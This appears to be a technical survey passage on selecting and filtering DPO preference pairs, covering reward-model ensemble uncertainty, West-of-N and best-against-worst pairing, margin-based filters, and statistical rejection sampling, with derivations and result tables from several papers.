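*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measured disagreement among ten reward models that shared a base model, training data and settings. It used four categories of prompts from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and computed the variance of the ten scores for each better response. In every category the mean variance was above 4 and the median above 3, so a typical standard deviation was about two points. This is a large spread, because a two-point lead corresponds to an 88% preference under the Bradley-Terry model.

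A filter on pairs needs the variance of the margins instead. The researchers plotted it and called it substantial too, so constant offsets can't be the whole explanation. The number of pairs a filter would discard also depends on how large the mean margins are.

The ten models were also not fully independent, because they shared a network. The researchers first trained one complete reward model based on Gemma-2B, then attached nine more output heads, froze the shared network and trained only the heads for half an epoch. With the network frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in a head's weights, so heads trained to convergence on the same pairs should make the same predictions for those pairs. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from differences in starting weights that half an epoch of training did not remove. But the shared network also gives every head the same features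 of a response, which removes one source of disagreement. Ten separately trained models could therefore disagree more or less than these heads did.

The variance was still useful in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a version that penalised policy changes more heavily where the ensemble's scores varied more. Among the ordinary policies, 29% ended with a lower reward than the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The two groups' average rewards did not differ significantly.

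*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) applied ten reward models to pairs that already had labels and computed the mean and standard deviation of each pair's margin. The mean was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the ensemble on average contradicted the label. For such a pair, either the label or the reward models may be wrong, and the margin alone is not enough to tell which.

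### The rejected response needs an upper estimate

The minimum and the lower bound use a low estimate for both responses. This guards against overrating the chosen response, but a low estimate of the rejected one makes the label look safer than it is. The minimum puts A five points ahead of D, the widest gap in the example, but model 1's scores indicate that D might be better.

A cautious claim that $a$ is better than $b$ has to hold even if $a$ is as bad, and $b$ as good, as the ensemble considers plausible. *ActiveUltraFeedback* defines a lower bound on the preference probability in this way:

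$$\underline p(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\underline r(a) - \overline r(b)\big)$$

Here $\underline r$ and $\overline r$ are the ensemble mean minus and plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If we instead use each response's lowest and highest scores as its bounds, A has the highest lower bound, at 2, and C has the lowest upper bound, at −0.5. The pair is therefore A over C, with a worst-case margin of 2.5. D is a poor candidate for rejection because its upper bound is 3.

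This rule can be too strict. It compares B's lowest score, 0.1, with D's highest, 3, and discards the pair, although all three models score B at least two points higher than D. The two scores it compares come from different models. A filter that uses each model's margin avoids this problem and still treats the two responses asymmetrically.

A over D can be a suitable training pair if the aim is to make the policy avoid uncertain responses. Training on it makes the uncertain response D less probable relative to A, which resembles pessimism in reinforcement learning. However, DPO will train the policy away from D even if D was the best of the four responses. If the aim is to have correct labels, A over C is the better pair, but it gives the policy no information about D.

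*ActiveUltraFeedback* also tests the opposite, optimistic approach with DeltaUCB, which selects the pair with the largest best-case margin, $\overline r(a) - \underline r(b)$. In the example, it selects B and D, with a margin of 7.2 when the bounds are one standard deviation from the mean. A separate judge then labels the pair, so a mistaken estimate need not produce a wrong label. Without that judge, the method would favour pairs with uncertain scores and then use those scores to label them.

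### Filters that use confidence and agreement

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule close to margin against spread to train simulated robots from preferences. Three reward models each give a probability that one stretch of behaviour is better than another. The filter keeps a comparison if the mean probability is above one threshold and the standard deviation is below another. It can therefore keep a comparison that a rule on raw scores would discard because its large margins vary too much. For example, margins of 5, 10 and 15 all give probabilities above 99%, so the probabilities barely differ, but the margins have a spread of 4.1 and fail the raw-score rule at $\kappa = 3$.

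Liu and colleagues also prove that wrong labels can change the average training loss by at most $\eta\Omega$, where $\eta$ bounds the share of wrong labels and $\Omega$ bounds the loss on any one comparison. Filtering lowers this bound by reducing $\eta$. The result applies to a reward model. It gives no finite bound for DPO unless something limits the implicit reward, because the DPO loss on a wrongly ordered pair can otherwise grow without limit. Liu and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds also narrow the range of the data, which can make the reward model less accurate.

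*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relied on one model's confidence rather than agreement between models. The model labelled pairs and was retrained on those it labelled with at least 80% confidence. One run started from PairRM, an existing reward model, and added no human labels. Its average accuracy on *RewardBench* rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but accuracy on the difficult chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues point to length biases to explain a similar drop in another model, since one chat category favours longer answers and the difficult one favours simpler answers. A confidence threshold offers little protection against such a bias if the bias itself makes the model confident.

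*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tests a filter that keeps an existing label if two reward models support it and reverses the label if they contradict it. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. With a single reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57% for one baseline, and 72% and 61% for another. This supports filtering by agreement, but the two-model filter may also have done better because its models were better than the baselines. The comparison covers only label accuracy, so it does not establish that a DPO-trained policy overoptimises less.

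*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out a DPO protocol that labels each pair by the mean of calibrated judge scores, discards near-ties and draws replacements until every experimental group has the same number of pairs. One group trains on the prompts where the judges disagree most, which are chosen before labelling; a cautious filter would exclude them. Discarding near-ties is also different from discarding disputed pairs. With a minimum margin of 1, this labelling rule would discard B over A and D over C in the example, but keep A over D.

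### What DPO learns from sampled labels

None of these filters establishes whether pessimism in the labels reaches the policy. The DPO loss does allow a derivation for an ideal case. Let $\tilde r(y)$ be a pessimistic score, such as the mean minus an uncertainty penalty $u(y)$. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, put this score in the KL-regularised objective and obtain the best policy

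$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar r(y) - u(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

They then change the DPO loss to account for the penalty. Suppose a developer instead keeps the ordinary loss and changes the labels. For each pair, the developer marks $a$ as chosen with probability $q = \sigma(\tilde r(a) - \tilde r(b))$, and otherwise marks $b$. If $\hat m$ is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for $a$ and $b$, the average loss over many such labels is

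$$-q \log \sigma(\hat m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\hat m)$$

Its derivative with respect to $\hat m$ is $\sigma(\hat m) - q$. The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma(\hat m) = q$, which means $\hat m = \tilde r(a) - \tilde r(b)$. If this holds for every pair, the implicit reward equals the pessimistic score plus a constant $c$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \tilde r(y) + c$$

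Solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(\tilde r(y)/\beta)$ and a constant. The probabilities must sum to one, so the constant is $1/Z$ and the result is $\tilde\pi$. With unlimited sampled labels covering all responses, ordinary DPO thus reaches the same policy as exactly maximising the pessimistic objective.

In the example, the lower bound with $\lambda = 1$ puts A 1.31 above B, so A wins 79% of the sampled labels. At $\beta = 0.5$, DPO then raises the ratio of A's probability to B's to about 14 times its value under the reference policy. If the labels were sampled from the mean scores instead, A would win only 33% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about a quarter of its reference value.

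The penalty affects a pair only through the difference between the two responses' uncertainties. If both responses have the same penalty, it cancels, and the label is as confident as it would be under the mean score. Houliston and colleagues note the same cancellation in their simplest penalised loss. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) derives the extreme case, in which a penalty that depends only on the prompt disappears from the DPO loss. Pessimistic scores therefore cannot make DPO more conservative across a whole prompt that is unlike the ensemble's training data, but a filter can drop that prompt.

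Dropping individual pairs has a surprisingly weak effect in this ideal case. Suppose the developer samples labels from the mean scores and applies unanimity, which leaves A–C, B–C and B–D. DPO learns that A leads C by 2.5, B leads C by 3.2 and B leads D by 2.7. Together these put A ahead of D by $2.5 - 3.2 + 2.7 = 2.0$, exactly the margin of the discarded pair A–D, so DPO still learns the disputed judgement from the remaining pairs. With $\kappa = 2$, only A–C and B–D remain, and the loss no longer determines how A compares with D. Even then, the filter doesn't make the policy pessimistic about D.

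Another way to sample labels is to pick one ensemble member at random for each pair and draw the label from that member's probability. A then beats D 71% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.92 instead of the mean margin of 2.0. This reduces confidence in the comparison without treating D as a bad response. However, A now leads D by 0.92 and D leads C by 0.23, which implies that A leads C by 1.15, but that lead is 2.5 in all three models. No single set of scores fits all these labels, so DPO can only fit them approximately.

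### What survives in hard labels

Most pipelines always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen instead of sampling the label, so $q$ is 1 whatever the size of the lead. The loss for the pair is then $-\log \sigma(\hat m)$, which no finite margin minimises. How far the policy moves depends on where training stops and how the network generalises between pairs. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier work that found DPO prone to overfitting when preferences are nearly deterministic.

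A penalty can therefore affect hard labels only by reversing a pair or by changing whether the pair enters the data. Replacing the mean with the lower bound at $\lambda = 1$ reverses two of the six pairs in the example, A–B and C–D. The other four give DPO exactly the same training examples as before, even though the margins of A–D, B–C and B–D have changed. The table shows A–D and B–C:

| Pair | Probability from mean scores | Probability from lower bounds | Hard label under both |
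|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 88% | 99% | A |
| B over C | 96% | 77% | B |

The lower bound would have made DPO much less certain about B over C if the labels had been sampled. Hard labels lose that doubt unless a filter removes the pair, so filters have more influence on hard labels than on sampled ones. Removing A over D from hard-labelled data does lose information, because knowing that A and B both beat C, and that B beats D, does not settle whether A beats D.

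Real datasets fall between these two cases, since a language model learns from many similar pairs. If detailed answers win 70% of comparisons across similar prompts, the model may learn a moderate preference for detail even though every label is hard. Hard labels can therefore preserve some information about the size of a preference, but this depends on how the model groups prompts, which the developer does not control.

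Practice also breaks the conditions for the exact result in other ways:

- Developers usually form one pair per prompt and label it once. Even if they sampled the label, they would get a single draw instead of a stable average.
- The pairs leave most responses uncovered, including the remaining candidates for the same prompt.
- Training stops after a limited number of steps, and the network cannot adjust the margin of each pair independently.
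- The derivation needs one score per response that stays the same in every comparison. The rule with a lower estimate for the chosen response and an upper estimate for the rejected one has no such score. Its probabilities for $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$ sum to less than one whenever the ensemble is uncertain, so it can select pairs but cannot supply probabilities for sampling their labels.

Switching to sampled labels would restore one condition but add label noise. Even for A and C, where all three models score A 2.5 higher, about 8% of the sampled labels would mark C as chosen. With only one label per pair, those errors would not average out within the pair, and DPO would train on them as on any other mislabelled example.

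## West-of-N: pairing the best and worst of many responses

Wrong labels are most likely when two responses are close in quality. If generating responses takes little compute, a developer can avoid close pairs by sampling many responses to a prompt and pairing only the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) called this method West-of-N, merging "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". They used it to train reward models rather than DPO policies, though they note that others were already building DPO pairs this way.

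### From N responses to one pair

The method has six steps:

1. Train a base preference model on existing labelled pairs.
2. Take an unlabelled prompt and sample $N$ responses from the policy.
3. Find the two responses for which the base model gives the highest probability that one beats the other.
4. Mark the winner as chosen and the loser as rejected. This is a pseudo-label, because no person checks it.
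5. Optionally, discard pairs that fail a filter.
6. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new ones together.

If the base model scores each response separately, step 3 only requires picking the responses with the highest and lowest scores. Pace and colleagues instead used a model that compares two responses directly, which can be more accurate because its preferences need not fit a single ranking. Comparing every pair among 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so they ran an elimination tournament. It starts with 32 random pairs, then runs separate knockout rounds for the winners and the losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remain. This takes 94 comparisons and finds the responses the model ranks highest and lowest, provided its preferences are consistent.

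Pace and colleagues tested two filters for step 5. One keeps the pairs on which the base model is most confident. The other adds up the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and drops the pairs with the lowest totals, so the remaining pairs resemble what the policy usually generates. They set both cut-offs by validation performance. Since longer texts tend to have lower total log-probabilities, the second filter probably also favours short responses.

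### The guarantee and its assumptions

Pace and colleagues assume that the base model's probability that one response beats another never differs from the true probability by more than $\epsilon$, for any prompt or pair. They prove that, as $N$ goes to infinity, the West-of-N label is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$.

The proof compares the West-of-N pair, $w$, with the pair $b$ that has the clearest true winner. The base model gives $w$ the highest probability of all pairs, so

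$$P^*(w) \;\ge\; P(w) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P(b) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P^*(b) - 2\epsilon$$

The last step sets $P^*(b)$ to 1. At least 90% of the labels are then guaranteed to be correct with $\epsilon = 0.05$, but with $\epsilon = 0.25$ the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than random labelling.

Setting $P^*(b)$ to 1 assumes that the policy can produce two responses with an undisputed winner. This assumption fails for prompts where all the policy's responses are about equally good. If the clearest pair has a true probability of 0.7, the guarantee at $\epsilon = 0.05$ falls to 60%.

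The assumption about $\epsilon$ is more demanding because it limits the base model's worst error rather than its average error. The base models agreed with 67–73% of held-out human labels, so they could still make severe errors on particular kinds of response. If the model greatly overrates even one kind, $\epsilon$ is large, and sampling more responses makes that kind more likely to appear. The theorem's assumption therefore excludes the errors that cause overoptimisation.

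### Results for reward models

The experiments used three datasets: 64,000 rated pairs of Reddit summaries, 170,000 pairs of dialogue responses that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four GPT-4-rated responses each. Pace and colleagues trained the base model on half of the preference data and made West-of-N pairs, with $N = 64$, using only the prompts from the other half. This let them compare the synthetic pairs with the human labels they had left out.

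Adding West-of-N pairs raised accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the human data typically adds about 1%. Pace and colleagues suggest the synthetic pairs helped more because they contained the policy's own responses, unlike much of the human data.

The researchers also compared West-of-N with two other sources of synthetic preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model labels pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD) creates each pair by using contrasting prompts, for example by requesting one coherent summary and one incoherent one. West-of-N generally brought larger gains than either, although RLAIF did well when GPT-4 was the judge.

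An ablation on the Reddit summaries tested which responses to pair. The last column gives the win rate of each reward model's top pick from 64 summaries against a single summary from the initial policy. A separately trained rater judged these comparisons.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy on confident human labels | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
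| Plus pairs of two sampled responses | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against a random response | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

With only two responses per prompt, the base model must label every pair, including near-ties, and the resulting noise made the new reward model slightly worse. Pairing the best response with a random one also lowered accuracy, so much of the benefit came from using the worst response as the rejected one.

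Both filters improved the reward model further. The confidence filter improved accuracy and best-of-N selection. The likelihood filter improved accuracy less, but the resulting reward model was better at picking good responses from the policy's own output. Earlier work had found that filtering human labels by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset caused this, and that human labels on close pairs carry information that a model's labels lack.

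These gains may not carry over to DPO. The new reward model learned from equal numbers of original and synthetic pairs, so the original data could correct some of the base model's mistakes, but many DPO pipelines train only on synthetic pairs. DPO also directly changes the probabilities of the selected responses, whereas a reward model only has to learn to rank them.

### What selection does to a scorer's errors

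The highest-scored response is partly the best one and partly the one whose score is most overestimated. A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the score is their sum. The averages for the top response are then:

| Responses sampled | Score | True quality | Overestimate | Correct best-against-worst labels |
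|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | About 92% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | Over 99% |

The bottom response mirrors this, with a quality of −1.66 and a score that is 1.66 too low at $N = 64$. More sampling makes the label more likely to be correct, even though the errors in both scores grow. This fits Pace and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels as $N$ grew, with no downturn up to 64.

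Less regular errors can reverse this. Suppose one response in a hundred contains an invented citation, and the scorer overrates citations so much that it always ranks such a response first. The chosen response would then contain an invented citation 5% of the time at $N = 5$, 47% at $N = 64$ and 87% at $N = 200$. In general, picking one of $N$ responses can multiply the average error by up to $N$. If the scorer badly underrates a rare kind of good response, such as a correct answer in an unusual format, these responses can likewise be overrepresented among the rejected ones, and DPO would then train the policy to avoid them.

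An ensemble would reduce these errors differently for the highest- and lowest-scored responses. Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth. In the simple model, the top-scored of 64 responses then has a true quality of 2.14 and an overestimate of only 0.43. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the true quality is 1.85 and the overestimate is 1.11.

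Using each response's lowest score further protects the choice of the best response. If only one of the five models overrates invented citations, the other four keep such a response from winning. But the same rule makes the choice of the worst response riskier as sampling increases. Five models give 64 responses a total of 320 scores, and one mistakenly low score can be enough to make a good response the rejected one. Choosing the worst response cautiously requires a high estimate of each response's quality instead. Pace and colleagues used one scorer at a time, so their experiments do not test whether these calculated benefits occur in practice.

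### Twenty-one pairings under DPO

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested best-against-worst pairs directly under DPO. They used four models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and scored the responses with ArmoRM, a public reward model. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. Length control adjusts for the advantage that longer answers have.

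Sampling more responses did not reliably help. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the win rate was 45.2% with five responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss was lowest with the larger samples, so it did not indicate the decline in win rate.

To find out which responses were responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They picked seven responses: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They paired these in all 21 possible ways, always using the higher-scored response as the chosen one. They then trained a separate policy on each pairing for each of the four models, for a total of 84 policies.

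The pairing of $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ won in most cases. It took the instruction-tuned Llama model to 48.2%, about three points above best-against-worst pairs from five responses. A smaller experiment with 400 responses per prompt gave these length-controlled win rates for the same model:

| Chosen response | Rejected: lowest | $\mu - 2\sigma$ | $\mu - \sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu + \sigma$ | $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
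|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 48.4% | 46.8% | 35.2% | – |

Almost all of the decline came from using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one. Replacing it with the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ added 7 points when the chosen response was the highest-scored, and 11 points when it was at $\mu + 2\sigma$. Replacing the highest-scored response with the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ added only 1.6 points, which is within the benchmark's sampling error. With 200 responses, that change made no difference. If overestimated scores at the top had caused the decline, avoiding the highest-scored response should have helped more.

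Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They argue that the score gap between the extremes widens roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$ until the DPO loss saturates and the pair provides little further training signal. But the DPO loss does not contain the reward model's scores, and the implicit margin is zero for every pair when training starts, however large the score gap. The loss would saturate only if the policy learned to separate extreme responses very quickly, which is plausible if the worst of 400 responses is obviously broken.

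The size of the gap also does not explain why the two ends differ. If scores were normally distributed, the highest of 400 would lie about $3\sigma$ above the mean and the lowest about $3\sigma$ below. Pairing the highest with $\mu - 2\sigma$ and pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the lowest would both give a gap of about $5\sigma$, yet the win rate was 49.1% for the first pairing and 39.4% for the second. A long tail of very low scores could account for some of this difference. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling, guards against such a tail by replacing extremely low scores with the running average. It stops once the expected gain in the top score is too small to justify the computation for another response. This saves computation, but it treats the reward model's score as the quality to be maximised, so it does not protect against overestimated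 responses.

The standard deviation in these experiments measures how much one reward model's scores vary across many responses to a prompt, not how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Ten reward models could all place a response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, or disagree completely about one that is average overall. Reward models may well disagree more about extreme responses, in which case an ensemble filter would remove some of the same pairs, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure this.

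For practical use, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the highest-scored of all $n$ responses as the chosen one and the lowest-scored of five random responses as the rejected one. They describe the rejected response as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, though the lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average only $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. This probably matters little, since $\mu - \sigma$ did almost as well in the table. With this rule, win rates generally rose as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, although the instruction-tuned Llama model's fell slightly after 100. The gains are modest for the extra computation. On that model, the developers of SimPO, a variant of DPO, had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five responses per prompt, while Xiao and colleagues' policy reached 49.1% with 400.

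### Evidence for large margins and for small ones

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a clear gap between the two responses is better, as long as the rejected one is not the very worst. Other studies have tested which margins in existing preference pairs make the best training data, with apparently opposite results.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) recommend large margins. They train an initial model on the full dataset, compute the absolute difference between its rewards for each pair's two responses, and keep the pairs with the largest differences. For DPO, they use the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model.

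Lin and colleagues start their justification from the fact that a hard label treats a probable preference as certain. If the first response wins with probability $p$ and leads by a margin $m$, the hard-label loss differs from the expected loss by $(1-p)m$. They average the square of this difference over the dataset and conclude that large, uniform margins reduce it. But their formula treats $p$ and $m$ as independent, although $p = \sigma(m)$ in the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the difference for a single pair is zero at a tie and largest at a margin of about 1.3. The gradients support their conclusion better, because the hard label changes the gradient with respect to the margin by $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 at a tie to 0.12 at a margin of 2.

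Their data also support the filter. GPT-4 compared 512 pairs from Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue dataset 12 times each. Its judgements matched fewer than half of the human labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83% in the fifth with the largest. In the DPO experiment, a Llama-2 model trained on the 60% of pairs with the largest differences beat the dataset's own chosen responses 73.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the full dataset and 62.2% for the best random subset. However, Lin and colleagues reported the best result from several subset sizes for each method, which favours the filter in the comparison with the full dataset. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, performance dropped when the filter kept too little data.

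Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the reverse. They compute the implicit reward gap with an existing DPO-trained model and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Their argument is that DPO gives these pairs larger gradients, so the policy has more to learn from them. They then trained a different model, an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 checkpoint, on each selection from four datasets. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

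| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random, 10% | SDPO, 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The smallest-gap pairs beat a random tenth of the data by about one point on each of the four datasets. That difference is within the sampling error for any single dataset, but its direction was consistent. SDPO, an earlier selection method, prefers pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which makes it the closest of these methods to a cautious filter. It never beat random selection in these tests, but this is only moderate evidence against it because Qi and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method.

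Training on a random tenth of the Skywork data also worked better than training on all of it, so some of the advantage over full-data training may come from training for fewer steps.

The gradient argument does not apply at the start of DPO, when the policy equals its reference and every pair therefore has an implicit margin of zero and the same gradient weight of 0.5. A small margin under the selecting model predicts large gradients later only if the pair is also difficult for the new policy. However, Qi and colleagues found that three different selecting models produced similarly useful data for reward-model training.

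They rank pairs by the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes before one with a gap of 0.1, even though −3 means that the selecting model strongly prefers the rejected response. Lin and colleagues use the absolute difference, so they would treat −3 as a large margin and also keep the pair. Neither method therefore removes labels that conflict with a model's strong preference.

The two recommendations conflict as general rules, because on the same dataset Lin and colleagues' filter would discard many of the pairs that Qi and colleagues select. But the experiments do not contradict each other. Lin and colleagues kept about half of a noisy human-labelled dataset, whereas Qi and colleagues kept a tenth of four other datasets, three of them synthetic. Discarding pairs with small margins should help when their labels are unreliable and hurt when the pairs are difficult but correctly labelled.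 This would reconcile the results, but neither study tested it by varying the amount of label noise.

Using pairs with small margins is harder to justify when the same reward model writes the label and measures the margin. The label always agrees with the model's own scores, so the labels with the narrowest leads are the most likely to be wrong. Xiao and colleagues used this design. In their 400-response test, pairing the highest-scored response with the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ gave the lowest win rate, 28.4%. The same model did best when trained on pairs with a gap of about $4\sigma$. An ensemble would help to separate safer small-margin labels from riskier ones, because a narrow average lead is more reliable when all members agree on it than when it combines large, opposing margins.

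### Current practice: the LLM-jp-4 recipe

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used best-against-worst pairs in a full training pipeline for Japanese language models, sampling only four responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. The highest and lowest of four normally distributed scores lie, on average, about one standard deviation above and below the mean, so this method mostly avoids the extreme responses that harmed Xiao and colleagues' policies.

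For helpfulness, the chosen response had to score at least 7 out of 10 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was instructed to consider correctness, relevance and depth, and not to penalise long reasoning. When several responses tied for the lowest score, the pipeline could pair the chosen response separately with two of them.

The larger model ended up with 144,131 pairs and the smaller one with 154,561. Only 1,193 of the smaller model's pairs, or 0.8%, came from the safety prompts. The number of pairs also depended on how long the model reasoned before answering. One mathematics source supplied 5,000 pairs at low reasoning effort but only 874 at high effort, probably because more reasoning made all four answers correct, which left no gap in their scores. The pipeline's length limits may also have removed some pairs.

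The minimum gap removes near-ties, but it also selects for the judge's mistakes. If all four answers to an easy question deserve an 8, accurate scoring would leave no gap, and the pipeline would discard the prompt. But if the judge mistakenly gives one answer a 4, the pair passes both thresholds and DPO trains the model to avoid a good answer. If the judge makes this mistake on 2% of good answers, about 8% of such prompts produce a false pair. Requiring a second judge to also give that answer a low score would reduce this to 0.16%, if the two judges' mistakes are independent.

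## Rejection sampling and filtered DPO: selection by a single reward model

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest relies on the reward model's most extreme scores. Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) relies on them less because it keeps responses at random, with a higher probability for higher scores. Filtered DPO drops a pair once the policy generates a response that scores above the pair's chosen one, and it adds no responses to the dataset. Both methods use a single reward model, which an ensemble could replace.

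### Why pairs might come from the optimal policy

DPO estimates the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from comparisons. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the compared responses should come from $\pi^*$. Preference datasets usually contain responses from other models, so many comparisons may be between responses that $\pi^*$ would rarely give.

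The argument for drawing pairs from $\pi^*$ is about efficiency, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that maximum-likelihood estimation requires them. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that one response beats another regardless of where they came from, so with unlimited data DPO would reach the same policy from any source that covers all responses. With limited data, however, the choice of pairs determines where the estimate is accurate, and accuracy matters most on the responses that the finished policy will give.

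The probability $\pi^*$ assigns to a response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. RSO can't sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but it can estimate $\pi^*$ by using a reward model in place of the true reward, then sample from that estimate by rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique. RLHF researchers also often use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does.

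### The acceptance rule

Rejection sampling draws from one distribution and discards some of the draws, so that the rest follow another. Here the two distributions are the reference policy and the estimated optimal policy, and the ratio of the second to the first is $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Dividing this ratio by its largest value gives the acceptance probability

$$a(y) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

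The sum $Z(x)$ cancels. The highest score over all possible responses is also unknown, so the algorithm uses the highest score among the candidates that remain. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also the reference policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. For each response, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and accept the response if the number is below $a(y)$. Remove accepted responses from the pool.
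4. Recompute the highest remaining score and go through the pool again, until there are eight accepted responses.
5. Split the eight into four pairs and let the reward model mark the better response in each.

The reward model, an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, compares two responses instead of scoring one. To get a score, the researchers compared each candidate with a randomly chosen response from the same policy and took the log-odds of winning. A candidate with an 88% chance of winning scores 2.

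The four responses from the earlier example show the rule at work, with the mean of the three models' scores as the single score. The percentages are for the first pass through the pool:

| Response | Score | Accepted at $\beta = 0.5$ | Accepted at $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.7 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 87% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.5% | 58% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2% | 53% |

The top response always passes. Once B has left the pool, A has the highest score, so it is certain to pass next. Selecting two of these four responses at $\beta = 0.5$ would therefore almost always give A and B. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the algorithm keeps only the highest-scored responses, and as $\beta$ grows, it accepts everything.

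Liu and colleagues prove that the distribution of accepted responses converges to the estimated optimal policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity. In practice, RSO moves the pairs towards that policy but may not reach it, partly because 64 candidates may be too few. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would give responses averaging 2 points above the reference policy's mean, but even the eight highest of 64 would average only 1.6 points above it. The researchers also sampled the candidates at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which gives a narrower range of responses than the reference policy itself.

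### What rejection sampling added

The main experiments trained a T5 policy with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in dialogues. The researchers compared the original human-labelled pairs with two kinds of synthetic pair, made from eight ordinary samples or from eight responses that had passed rejection sampling. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own reference responses, all with the DPO loss:

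| Task and source of pairs | Proxy reward model | Gold reward model | PaLM 2-L as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: human-labelled | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% |
| Summaries: ordinary samples | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% |
| Summaries: rejection sampling | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% |
| Dialogue: human-labelled | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% |
| Dialogue: ordinary samples | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| Dialogue: rejection sampling | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% |

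On dialogue, nearly all of the gain came from replacing the dataset's responses with the policy's own and labelling them with the reward model. Rejection sampling then added only 1.4 points under PaLM 2-L, compared with 2.8 on summaries. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, rejection sampling instead helped more on dialogue (3.5 points) than on summaries (0.4 points).

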